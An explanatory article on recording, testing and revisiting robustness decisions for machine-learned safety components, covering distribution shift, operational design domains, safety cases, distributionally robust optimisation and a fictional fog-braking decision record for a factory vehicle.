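# Recording, testing and revisiting robustness decisions in machine-learning safety systems

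## What an ML-enabled safety system assumes about its environment

An ML-enabled safety system has a machine-learned component that helps to prevent harm or could cause harm by failing. In machine learning (ML), software acquires its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include emergency braking in cars, software that helps doctors read scans, and filters that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, similarly counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. The second condition covers components with no protective purpose, such as a route planner that could steer a vehicle into someone.

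Developers build a machine-learning component from data gathered under one set of conditions, and the component then operates under another. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build the component and the data it receives in operation. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when inputs or operating conditions change.

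### A vehicle that brakes for people

A driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a factory hall might have a front camera that feeds a neural network. The network estimates whether a person is in the way, and the vehicle brakes if so. Transport Journal described a similar product, a camera for Hyster forklifts that detects pedestrians up to five metres away and can gradually slow the truck while the driver keeps control. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near but lets it carry on when a driverless vehicle passes.

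The usual alternatives are light barriers, cages and slow machines, which protect workers but reduce output. A light barrier has a written functional specification that requires it to cut the power within a stated time if anything interrupts the beam. An engineer can check the device against that specification. Nobody can write an equivalent one for the camera model, because it would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a person. Developers instead collect images, mark the people in them and train the model on the result. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies consensus study by a US committee of engineers and computer scientists, concludes that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. Kurzidem and colleagues agree. They see a paradox in this, because machine learning is most useful where an exact specification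 is impossible, and without one the result is hard to verify.

Some of the specification is stated only in words. The Fraunhofer team began with a requirement on the whole system, that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. It also described the function in plain language, as taking in sensor data and outputting either "person detected" or "no person present". The team could not derive a definite performance requirement for the model in advance, so it approached one through repeated rounds of training and evaluation.

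Gaps in a dataset are harder to see than gaps in a document. A reader may notice that a written requirement omits kneeling workers, but could easily miss that none of a hundred thousand images shows one. The model still produces an answer for a kneeling worker, and safety then depends on what a National Academies committee calls a form of smoothness, the assumption that an input lying between known examples should get a response between theirs. Data can also specify things that nobody intended. The committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Similarly, if every worker in the factory images wears an orange vest, the data specify a person in an orange vest. The committee therefore wants designers to state how much training data a component needs and along which dimensions those data must vary.

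The same study gives five reasons why learned components fit badly into established safety engineering:

- They are statistical, so some error remains even after good training.
- Nobody can trust them on inputs outside the coverage of their training data, and "coverage" is hard to define for images, since every image is far from every other in raw pixels.
- Existing methods have difficulty deciding whether a new input falls inside that coverage.
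- Engineers cannot inspect the internals of a large network for gaps.
- Small, deliberate changes to an input can cause large mistakes.

The National Academies compare 97 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough because one figure describes a single component on a benchmark and the other a whole system. Still, it explains why the committee expects the rest of the design to make up for the model's errors through extra sensors, fault detection and cautious control.

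### Three kinds of shift

Write x for a camera frame and y for the right answer to it: 1 if the frame shows a person so close that the vehicle must brake, 0 if it does not. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of frame and answer. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(x) describes how often each kind of frame appears, and P(y) how common each answer is. P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the frame, and P(x | y) describes what frames look like given the answer. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift, its term for distribution shift, as any difference in P(x, y) between training and use. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

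In an input shift (also "covariate shift"), P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, the factory might start running at night under dimmer lamps. Frames become darker, but a frame with a person two metres ahead still calls for braking. The model may fail anyway, because it was trained on few dark frames.

In a prevalence shift ("label shift" or "prior probability shift"), P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose 1 frame in 100 required braking when the developers collected their data, and a new picking station along the route raises this to 1 in 10, but people look the same as before. If a blurred frame is 20 times as likely to occur when a person is in the way as when nobody is, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that the vehicle must brake is about 17 percent at the old prevalence and about 69 percent at the new one. A vehicle that brakes above 50 percent,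 but whose model still reflects the old prevalence, would drive on.

In a concept shift, the relation between x and y changes. For example, the plant might start loading heavier pallets, so that the vehicle needs eight metres to stop instead of five. A frame with a person six metres ahead would look the same as before, but the correct y would change from 0 to 1.

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. If engineers know the new prevalence, they can use Bayes' theorem to correct the model's probabilities without changing the model, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains; in the example they would multiply the odds by 11. Concept shift is generally hard to adapt to, because the relation has changed in an unknown way, and here the developers would need new labels. Engineers cannot identify the kind of shift from camera frames alone. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023)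 notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish a prevalence shift from an input shift, so someone has to know that the plant changed its lamps or opened a picking station. In practice, changes also occur together, since a new picking station brings new shelving and clothing as well as more people. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered cases in which both factors change impossible to solve.

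Authors define covariate shift differently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie their definitions to the direction of causation and reserve the term for problems in which the inputs determine the answer. Under that definition, dimmer lamps would count as a concept shift for the vehicle, because the people in the scene cause the pixels and not the reverse. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, drop the causal condition. Their example of covariate shift is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. This usage suits engineering better because it distinguishes a change in how the scene looks from a change in the right answer.

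All three shifts can happen without anyone intending the system to fail. An attack can also change the distribution, but it needs a different kind of assumption. Engineers can estimate how often dust collects on the lens and how thick it gets. An attacker who prints a pattern on a jacket to hide from the camera looks for the input the model handles worst, however rare it is in ordinary use. The assumption about an attack is therefore a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and can do. Owotogbe and colleagues separate adversarial from non-adversarial robustness for this reason, and add that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to another. For example, a vehicle that passes its dust tests may still fail to detect someone wearing the jacket.

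### Stating, arguing and checking the conditions

No developer can promise that the vehicle will withstand every shift, so the promise needs limits. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as place, lighting, speed or patient group, in which the developers intend a system to work. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the idea began in the car industry and has spread to aviation, and stresses that an ODD only approximates real conditions. It can be easy to write down ranges for single parameters, but it is often harder to specify how the parameters depend on one another. One entry in the Fraunhofer team's ODD limits human walking speed to 1.6 metres per second. A worker who runs across the hall is outside the domain, so the safety claim does not cover that worker.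 *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that the domain is part of the claim, and that extending the claim requires new evidence.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the vehicle, it would use test results from the hall and stated assumptions about lighting, clothing and speed to support the claim that collisions are improbable. Hodge and colleagues note that developers must maintain the case for as long as the system operates, because the environment changes.

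A monitor checks during operation whether an assumption or safety limit still holds, and starts a response if it does not. A simple example is a light sensor that slows the vehicle when the hall gets too dark. A novelty detector is a monitor that flags inputs unlike the training data. It is often a learned component itself and can make its own errors.

### The loop from choice to revision

These pieces fit into a cycle. The vehicle's developers first choose which changes it must withstand, such as lighting down to a stated level. Each change, with its limits, is an assumed shift. A robustness decision consists of the choice of assumed shifts, the performance required under them and the response when conditions exceed them. The developers record the decision and their reasons, then test the model on dim frames against an acceptance criterion, the result a test must reach for the claim to count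 as met. After deployment they watch the light readings and near misses. They also set triggers in advance, which are conditions that oblige them to reopen the decision, such as a month in which the lighting repeatedly falls below the limit. Revision may mean a new model, a new monitor or a narrower ODD.

Traditional safety engineering follows the more linear V-model, which runs down from requirements through design to implementation, then back up through testing to acceptance and maintenance. The National Academies conclude that the V-model needs to change for learned components. The Fraunhofer team likewise uses an inner loop of data collection, training, evaluation and mitigation before release, and an outer loop that continues after release. The team describes the inner loop in detail but shows the outer one only as a dashed line in a diagram.

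### Novelty inside the ODD

Many systems can run into trouble within their ODD, not only at its edge. According to Finding 3-3 of the National Academies, they operate in an "open world", where new kinds of object and event appear even while every stated condition holds. The factory's ODD may allow "persons on foot" but include nothing about the powered exoskeletons that the plant buys two years later.

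Hodge and colleagues distinguish the operational design domain (ODD) from the part of it that the model has learned. In their example, a model detects European traffic signs, so a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is within the ODD, but the model can't learn it from the few training images available. The model may also fail to learn a European sign that has enough images, because of how the developers tuned the training. A monitor that checks only the ODD's written limits would catch the Chinese sign but miss the other two.

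Under Finding 3-3, developers therefore need an outer loop in which they detect and characterise novelties, then extend the system by collecting data and retraining. For the exoskeletons, they would gather separate sets of images for training and verification, retrain the detector, and perhaps change how much room the vehicle leaves. Until they finish, the vehicle has to respond safely to something it cannot classify, for instance by slowing down.

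The outer loop depends on a person or system noticing the novelty, and Finding 3-7 concerns that step. Learned components, and novelty detectors in particular, are valid only if the training data vary in every important way in which new cases will differ. Developers cannot check this before deployment. Networks tend to represent only the features that their training task requires. If everyone in the factory images stands upright, the network may never learn to represent posture, and it may classify a worker lying on the floor as neither a person nor a novelty. Testing on known novelties held back from training helps only if future novelties resemble them, which is uncertain.

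The committee described what was known at the end of 2024 and covered only physical systems, not chatbots. Its accuracy figures will go out of date sooner than Finding 3-7, which follows from the fact that no test set contains data from the future. How much the finding matters depends on the site. The committee observes that an industrial robot can have a reasonably predictable environment, while a self-driving car's is much less predictable. A factory can also keep its surroundings constant by fixing the lighting, requiring vests and keeping visitors off the route. Each such rule reduces the number of ways in which the data must vary, but adds an assumption that holds only while people follow the rule.

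## Choosing which changes in the environment to design for

Fixed lamps and compulsory vests remove some of the variation in a factory hall, but developers still have to decide which remaining changes the vehicle must withstand, and up to what limit. Safety engineers usually start from possible injuries and work back to the conditions that could lead to them.

### From a hazard to a limit

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives limits for a car that parks itself. The driver leaves the car at a handover point, and the car drives to a free space, braking when a neural network detects an obstacle within a critical distance. The safety requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while the car is moving.

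The analysis begins with an "ability graph", a diagram that breaks the driving task into abilities and links each ability to the conditions it needs. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on the weather, the sun's angle, the lighting and the layout of the site. These classes are too broad to test, so the researchers take a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and trace the events that come before and after it. The conditions relevant to detection include rain, fog, snow, lighting and speed. Those relevant to braking, which comes later, include wet, snowy or gravelly ground. Looking only for conditions that confuse the camera would have missed the ground, which matters because a detection that is early enough on dry concrete may be too late on snow.

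Each condition then gets a unit and numerical bands. Fog is measured by visibility, with boundaries between its five bands at 1,610, 805, 244 and 60 metres. The bands cover every possible fog, so they set no limit until someone decides which ones belong to the ODD. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose refining such limits with simulation. A decision tree, a learned set of if-then rules, separates the combinations of values in which the car stayed safe from those in which it did not.

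Engineers would need to check those rules. If the fog value in the published example means visibility, as it does in the list of bands, then at over 57 km/h in heavy rain the rules count visibility below about 2.6 kilometres as inside the ODD and better visibility as outside it. This is the reverse of the expected result, and it probably reflects which simulations the researchers happened to run.

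A hazard analysis covers only the conditions that its writers think of. The National Academies committee suggests having several teams write the requirements independently, since good agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are valid. It also suggests collecting or synthesising data along each dimension that must vary, such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles. Rare cases need particular attention, because a model can have a low average error and still do badly on them. The committee gives the example of a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats many veterans or people from rural areas.

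*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) quotes European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidance that the operational design domain (ODD) of a learned component must provide a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing its data. A condition that developers leave out of the ODD is therefore likely to be missing from the training data too.

Developers next set the acceptance criterion. The committee recommends plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves with more training data, and extrapolating it to estimate how much data a given target would need. Suppose that ten times as many fog images halve the error in fog. Cutting that error from 10 to 2.5 percent would take a hundred times as many images, and the developers might prefer to add a radar sensor or make the vehicle drive more slowly. The target is a compromise between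 the cost of data, the component's error rate and the cost of handling its errors elsewhere in the design. It should also differ between scenarios, because the possible harm differs. The number of test samples needed for each condition is a separate calculation.

The vehicle needs another way to stay safe outside the ODD, and a detector that recognises when conditions have left it. Designers have to set the detector's sensitivity so that it catches essentially all departures without too many false alarms. Slowing down is sometimes better than stopping. If a vision system cannot identify something 100 metres ahead, the committee would have the vehicle slow down and move closer, which may be enough for the system to recognise it.

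Makers of driverless cars will have to show regulators much of this work. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft from earlier that year required manufacturers to describe the ODD and organise their evidence in a safety case, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

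### Three ways to state an assumed shift

Suppose the factory vehicle's route crosses an open yard between two halls, and fog sometimes settles in the yard. The developers can record their assumption about fog as a scenario, a perturbation or a set of distributions.

A scenario catalogue divides the operational design domain (ODD) into situations. One entry might be a person crossing the yard at dawn, with visibility between 60 and 244 metres, while the vehicle turns out of a doorway. The National Academies favour this approach because developers can then collect data for each scenario and demand a lower error rate where the harm would be worse. People who know the site can also read the catalogue and object to it. However, it contains only what its writers imagined, and the number of combinations grows quickly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based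 Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this practice, which it associates with self-driving road vehicles, with its own proposal for aircraft, which defines the ODD through the parameters of the data and the dimensions along which they vary.

A perturbation set starts from images that the developers already have. For example, T_s(x) is image x with artificial fog of strength s added, and the model must give the right answer to T_s(x) for every s up to a stated maximum. This requires no new photographs or labelling, because a computer can make any number of labelled foggy images from one labelled photograph of the yard in clear air. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) uses a common set of 15 such corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, frost and fog, each with numbered severity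 levels. These levels are settings in a program, though, so someone still has to work out what visibility in metres each fog level corresponds to.

The last option is to assume that the conditions of use will stay within some statistical distance of the training data. This covers any change, foreseen or not, that is small enough by the chosen measure, so the designer does not have to name specific changes such as fog.

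### Distributionally robust optimisation and the choice of ρ

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) turns this last kind of assumption into a training method. It solves

min_θ sup_{Q : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ} E_Q[loss(θ; x, y)]

P is the distribution of the training data, and θ is the model's adjustable parameters. The loss is a penalty for each wrong or poor answer, and E_Q is its average when the data follow a distribution Q. D measures how far Q is from P. For any given θ, the supremum (sup) is the highest average loss that any Q within distance ρ of P can produce. The minimisation finds the θ with the lowest worst-case average. When ρ is zero, Q must equal P, and the method reduces to ordinary training.

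Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show what the method does to the training data. If D is the chi-squared divergence, the worst average equals

inf_η { √(1 + 2ρ) · √(E_P[(loss − η)₊²]) + η }

where (loss − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold η, or zero if it does not. Examples with losses below the threshold drop out of the first term, so the model concentrates on the examples it finds hard. In return the developers get a guarantee. If the distribution in use lies within ρ of P, the average loss cannot exceed the worst-case value.

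In the yard, suppose model A makes an error on 1 percent of frames in clear air and on 10 percent in fog. Fog was present for 5 percent of operating time when the developers collected their data, so the average error was 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 percent. The plant then adds a dawn shift, and fog rises to 30 percent of operating time. The model and the appearance of fog have not changed, but the average error is now 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 10 = 3.7 percent.

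The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common choice for D, is the sum of Q × ln(Q/P) over the possible conditions. For the new weather mix it is 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.95), or about 0.32. A developer who had chosen a ρ of 0.1 would have excluded the dawn shift from the assumption, probably without knowing it.

The choice of ρ can also change which model the method prefers. Let model B have an error of 2 percent in clear air and 5 percent in fog. If only the weather mix can vary, each ρ allows fog up to a certain share of operating time, with these average errors at that extreme:

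| ρ | Largest share of fog | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.45% | 2.15% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 2.19% | 2.40% |
| 0.10 | 17% | 2.56% | 2.52% |
| 0.324 | 30% | 3.70% | 2.90% |
| 1 | 56% | 6.00% | 3.67% |

Model A is the better choice if ρ is below about 0.09, and model B is better above that. The images from the yard provide no evidence about which side of this threshold ρ falls on.

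A value of ρ is also meaningful only for a specified measure. The same change in the weather comes to about 0.66 by the chi-squared divergence, as Duchi and Namkoong define it, so a ρ of 0.5 would exclude the dawn shift under that measure but include it under the other. Both measures only allow reweighting of what P already contains. If the developers had photographed the yard in a dry summer and had no fog images, no finite ρ would cover fog. Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move from one example to another, do allow examples that are absent from P, but Duchi and Namkoong note that the resulting problems are harder to compute.

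Researchers have proposed several ways to choose the radius ρ from data. Duchi and Namkoong call how to choose it an important open question, and suggest the heuristic of splitting the training data into deliberately dissimilar groups and choosing the ρ that works best across them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that many methods rely on heuristic or even arbitrary choices, and offers a similar approach. It orders the examples within each group along a line by similarity, holds out the 20 percent at each end in turn, and keeps the radius that gives the best accuracy on minority groups. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) includes methods that first correct the distribution at the centre of the set, but these also need a radius, which the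 experiments select empirically.

All of these procedures use variation within the available data to estimate future variation. In the yard, the change comes from a new shift plan, which appears in no photograph. Statistical formulas that tie ρ to the sample size don't help either, because they account only for the error in estimating P from a finite sample, and so shrink ρ as the data grow. A developer with a million images would get a radius close to zero, even if the following winter were much foggier.

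Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, give a formula for what is at stake. Using a Wasserstein distance with radius r, they prove that the error in the new environment, beyond the best achievable there, is at most

L × (distance from the new distribution to the set) + penalty(r) + terms that do not depend on r

where L limits how fast the loss can change from one input to a similar one. The first term falls as the set grows and reaches zero once the set includes the new distribution. The penalty grows with r, because the model guards against more and more changes that never happen. A good radius is therefore close to the size of the actual shift, which the developers do not know in advance. Li and colleagues conclude that without some information about the shift it is hard to set the radius in a principled way. For the vehicle,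 that information would come from weather records and the people who plan the shifts.

### The cost of assuming too much or too little

An assumption that is too broad reduces accuracy in ordinary conditions. Model B makes twice as many errors as model A in clear air, and if fog never rises above 5 percent of operating time, using model B raises the plant's average error without any benefit. In their experiments, Duchi and Namkoong found that better results on hard inputs usually came with moderately worse average performance.

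Designing for a broader range of changes also takes more data. Duchi and Namkoong study a family of divergences in which a parameter k controls how far Q may depart from P for a given ρ. For the chi-squared divergence (k = 2), halving the gap to the best achievable worst-case loss takes roughly four times as many examples, as in ordinary statistics. At k = 1.5, which allows larger departures, it takes roughly eight times as many.

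Plant staff would notice needless stops first. If the developers exclude fog from the ODD and the vehicle stops whenever fog appears, it loses 5 percent of its operating time under the old shift plan and 30 percent under the new one. False alarms in clear air add to the lost time.

An assumption that is too narrow leaves people exposed to conditions that nobody has tested. After the dawn shift begins, 81 percent of model A's errors happen in fog, which made up 5 percent of the data. An acceptance criterion based only on average error can hide this problem. If the average had to be below 2 percent, model A would pass at 1.45 percent, then exceed the limit once fog took up more than about 11 percent of operating time. A separate criterion for fog would have revealed the 10 percent error from the start.

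One of these mistakes is also easier to notice than the other. Workers will complain about a vehicle that keeps stopping, but an omitted condition may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt. Developers can still narrow the ODD after incidents, as Waymo has done with its driverless taxis.

### Whether synthetic changes predict natural ones

Perturbation tests are useful only if models that perform better in artificial fog also perform better in real fog. Two 2020 studies of image classifiers reached different conclusions. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al.) tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic changes often gave little or no robustness to natural ones. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks et al.) found that training on artificially altered images could improve results on some natural changes.

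Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether scores on artificially corrupted images predict scores in real conditions for models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, person, car and so on. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. The researchers scored each model on Cityscapes images with artificial corruptions and on photographs of similar streets in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. They set the corruptions to severity level 3, because level 1 is too weak to matter and level 5 is too strong. Averaged over all corruptions, the correlation between a model's synthetic and real scores was 0.76.

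The correlations behind this average varied widely. For snow the correlation was 0.87, even though artificial snow doesn't look like real snow to a person. For fog it was only 0.35, and between artificial changes in brightness and real night scenes it was 0.27. Artificial frost, which overlays a picture of frost on the image, predicted performance in real fog better (0.68) than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which natural condition it can stand in for.

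A safety claim needs real photographs of such conditions, although Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable enough proxy to make them unnecessary. Models with better synthetic scores tend to have better real ones, which helps developers choose between candidates. But this correlation does not give the error rate in real fog, which the acceptance criterion is about. The correlations are also weakest for fog and darkness, the conditions that matter most in the yard. Developers could use artificial fog to discard poor models early, but they would need real fog images to accept one.

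The National Academies also doubt that simple perturbations can capture the weather. They suggest in their report that generative models, which learn to produce realistic images, could supply better perturbations. The developers would still have to show that the generated fog resembles the fog in the yard.

### Designing for the worst case or for shifts already observed

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares a model for the worst distribution in an assumed set. An alternative is to study how environments have changed and prepare for similar changes. Duchi and Namkoong defend the worst-case approach by arguing that developers usually do not know the new distribution before deployment and cannot collect data from it. The approach is also attractive for a safety function because the guarantee covers every distribution in the set, including those no one thought to list.

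Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, object that few researchers check whether real shifts resemble the assumed ones. They compared 22 methods on seven shifts in tabular data, such as census records, using over 86,000 model configurations. DRO methods' results varied greatly with their settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one shift to the next. Liu and colleagues also examined 169 pairs of source and target data in which accuracy dropped by more than 8 percentage points. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87 percent of these pairs.

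In one case, Liu and colleagues trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earns over 50,000 dollars a year, then applied it in Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell from 81.7 to 71.4 percent. When they added a variable for English proficiency, the model reached 81.8 percent in California and 79.7 percent in Puerto Rico. A robust method that only reweighted the original records could not have supplied the missing variable. They also found that a small sample of validation data from the new environment helped considerably. In slides from 2024, they summarise wider benchmark research as showing that larger training sets provide robustness and algorithmic fixes do not, although the cost of collecting data still limits what developers can do.

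These findings apply only partly to a camera. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues examined 7,650 pairs of tabular distributions and again found concept shift more common, but they note that input shift dominates in image data. A photograph usually contains the information a model needs to answer correctly, which a census record may lack. Teams can also learn only from shifts that have already happened. A team about to install its first vehicle has no sample from the new site, and a record of past changes would not contain next year's exoskeletons.

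One weakness of worst-case design is that it can guard against implausible changes, as the yard example shows. The table of errors for models A and B let only the weather mix vary, but the DRO formula lets Q put extra weight on any frames, including exactly those the model gets wrong. With ρ at 0.32, just enough to include the dawn shift, the worst distribution in this unrestricted set gives model A an error of about 19 percent, compared with 3.7 percent under the dawn shift itself. Training against the larger figure would mean giving up accuracy to prepare for a world in which difficult frames cluster together for no physical reason. In this way, a single robust solution can become what the National Academies calls "extremely conservative".

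Several researchers design only for worst cases that could plausibly happen. *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (2021) combines a limit on how far the data distribution can shift with a causal model of which parts of the environment can change, and argues that the results are more realistic and less conservative. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, ask for "adverse but plausible" distributions because historical data show, at best, the past distribution.

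The choice of method can also depend on how much the developers know about a shift. Li and colleagues favour DRO when the shift's size is known but its direction is not. They find that robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the developers have underestimated the size. In this method, developers set a tolerable average loss on the training data, then choose the model whose loss grows most slowly as conditions move away from those data. The yard is closer to the second case, since the developers expect more fog but may not know how much. However, Li and colleagues tested their theory on inventory problems, not cameras.

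The National Academies propose a learning task that suits the yard better. Developers would divide the work into scenarios, estimate the harm in each, and keep the total risk below a limit for every mix of scenarios within a stated range. They would base that range on past observations and local knowledge. If weather records and the shift plan suggest that fog could be present for at most 40 percent of operating time, the developers can test the models at 40 percent, the worst case in the range. With average error limited to 3.5 percent, model B would pass with 3.2 percent and model A would fail with 4.6 percent.

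## Recording a robustness decision

An engineer who joins the plant a year after the team chose model B may notice only that it does worse than model A in clear air, and replace it. With a written record, the engineer can also see why the team chose B. Laws require some makers to keep such records, but the people who later change the system need them most. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, want developers to record the assumptions behind each learned component and to issue a new version of this record whenever the model, its training data, its ODD or the evidence from operation changes.

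### A record for the factory vehicle in fog

The entries below are fictional, but they continue the yard example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Braking model B, release 1.4; camera C1, firmware 3.2; top speed 3 m/s |
| Claim | Model B decides correctly whether to brake often enough to meet the criterion below, in fog and in clear air |
| Assumed shift and limits | Fog with visibility of 60 to 244 metres, for up to 40 percent of operating time in any month. Thicker fog, snow and night work are outside the ODD |
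| Acceptance criterion | Average error of at most 3.5 percent with 40 percent fog, and at most 6 percent in fog alone. Set on 5 October 2026 |
| Reasons | The dawn shift raises fog from 5 to about 30 percent of operating time. In ten years of weather records, no month would have exceeded 40 percent |
| Rejected alternatives | Model A: 4.6 percent average error at 40 percent fog. Stopping in all fog: too much lost time. Adding radar: no suitable unit before the dawn shift starts |
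| Evidence | Test T-118, 12 November 2026: 200 errors in 4,000 fog frames and 120 errors in 6,000 clear frames, none of them from the training data |
| Residual risk | Fog may hide a person for many frames in a row. At 1.5 m/s, the vehicle has about 2.4 seconds to detect someone standing five metres ahead before it must brake |
| Owner | The head of vehicle safety, who decides whether the vehicle may keep running |
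| Linked monitor | Visibility sensor at the yard door. Below 244 metres, the vehicle slows to 1.5 m/s. Below 60 metres, or without a reading, it waits in the hall |
| Triggers | Fog above 35 percent of operating time in a month; a missed person in fog, even without injury; a new model, camera, firmware version, load or shift plan |
| Expiry | 16 November 2027 |

The dates show that the team set the criterion before it ran the test. A team that had already seen model B's average error of 3.2 percent could easily have decided that 3.5 percent was good enough. The record also defines fog in metres of visibility, so that the testers and the visibility sensor use the same definition. If the testers had counted a morning with 500 metres as foggy, the 5 percent error would apply to easier conditions than the ones in the claim.

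The first trigger is at 35 percent, which gives the owner some time to act before fog reaches the 40 percent limit. The shift plan needs its own trigger because sensors cannot detect a planned change in shifts. Someone in the planning office has to know that the record exists and whom to tell.

### What an auditor would look for

An outside auditor would need most of the same entries. In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published 43 requirements for robustness audits, derived from 74 studies they selected after screening 2,890 records. One requires an audit to define its claim, the boundary of the system, the disturbances it covers, its assumptions and any exclusions, with reasons. Others concern residual risks, the changes that call for a new assessment, and who may approve continued use while a problem is unsolved.

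The researchers then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement on a five-point scale. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2 percent showed agreement or strong agreement. The figure was 86.7 percent for documenting risks, evidence and conclusions, and lowest, at 71.9 percent, for giving stakeholders a larger part in the audit if a failure would affect them more.

In the written comments, one respondent warned against reassessing a system after every minor change, which supports naming the changes that matter as triggers. Two others pointed out that the list ignored components from outside suppliers, and the researchers added a 44th requirement to cover them. The same concern applies to the yard, where a firmware update from the camera's maker could change how the camera processes images. The record therefore names the firmware version and treats a new one as a trigger.

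The survey measured whether practitioners find the requirements relevant. Owotogbe and colleagues did not test the requirements in real audits, so nobody yet knows whether an audit that follows them finds more problems. Only 8.3 percent of the 1,720 people invited replied. The respondents were also fairly inexperienced, as 57 percent of the final sample were aged 18 to 24 and 40 percent had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Since a large majority found each requirement relevant, the ratings give little help to a team that has time for only ten and must choose among them.

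### How a safety case links claims, assumptions and evidence

The record covers a single decision, and the safety case connects that decision to the claim that the whole vehicle is safe enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, distinguish claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption.

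Nobody can test directly whether a vehicle is "adequately safe", so engineers divide that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support or refute each of them. For the yard, part of the resulting tree might look like this:

- **Claim:** fog in the yard does not lead the vehicle to hit anyone.
  - **Subclaim 1:** the model meets its error limits in fog of 60 to 244 metres. *Evidence:* test T-118.
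  - **Subclaim 2:** the vehicle stops in time despite the remaining errors. *Evidence:* braking trials in the yard.
  - **Subclaim 3:** the vehicle stays out of the yard in thicker fog. *Evidence:* tests of the visibility sensor.
  - **Side claim:** model errors, late braking and excessively thick fog are the only ways in which fog can cause a collision. *Evidence:* the hazard analysis.
  - **Assumption:** fog takes up at most 40 percent of operating time.

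Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step in such a tree to be deductive where possible, meaning that the lower claims together guarantee the one above. Without the side claim, the three subclaims would only suggest that the vehicle is safe in fog, because fog might cause a collision in a fourth way. Writing the side claim down gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge. For example, the reviewer could point out that the three subclaims do not cover a cold lens, which may mist over when the vehicle returns from the yard to the warm hall, where the visibility sensor reports clear air.

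The assumption about operating time, by contrast, can't be tested in advance, because it depends on next winter's weather. The weather records make the assumption plausible, and the 35 percent trigger alerts the owner when it is close to failing.

### The deployment stage of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable patterns for arguments about learned components and the steps for producing the evidence. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment, and each stage produces part of the safety case.

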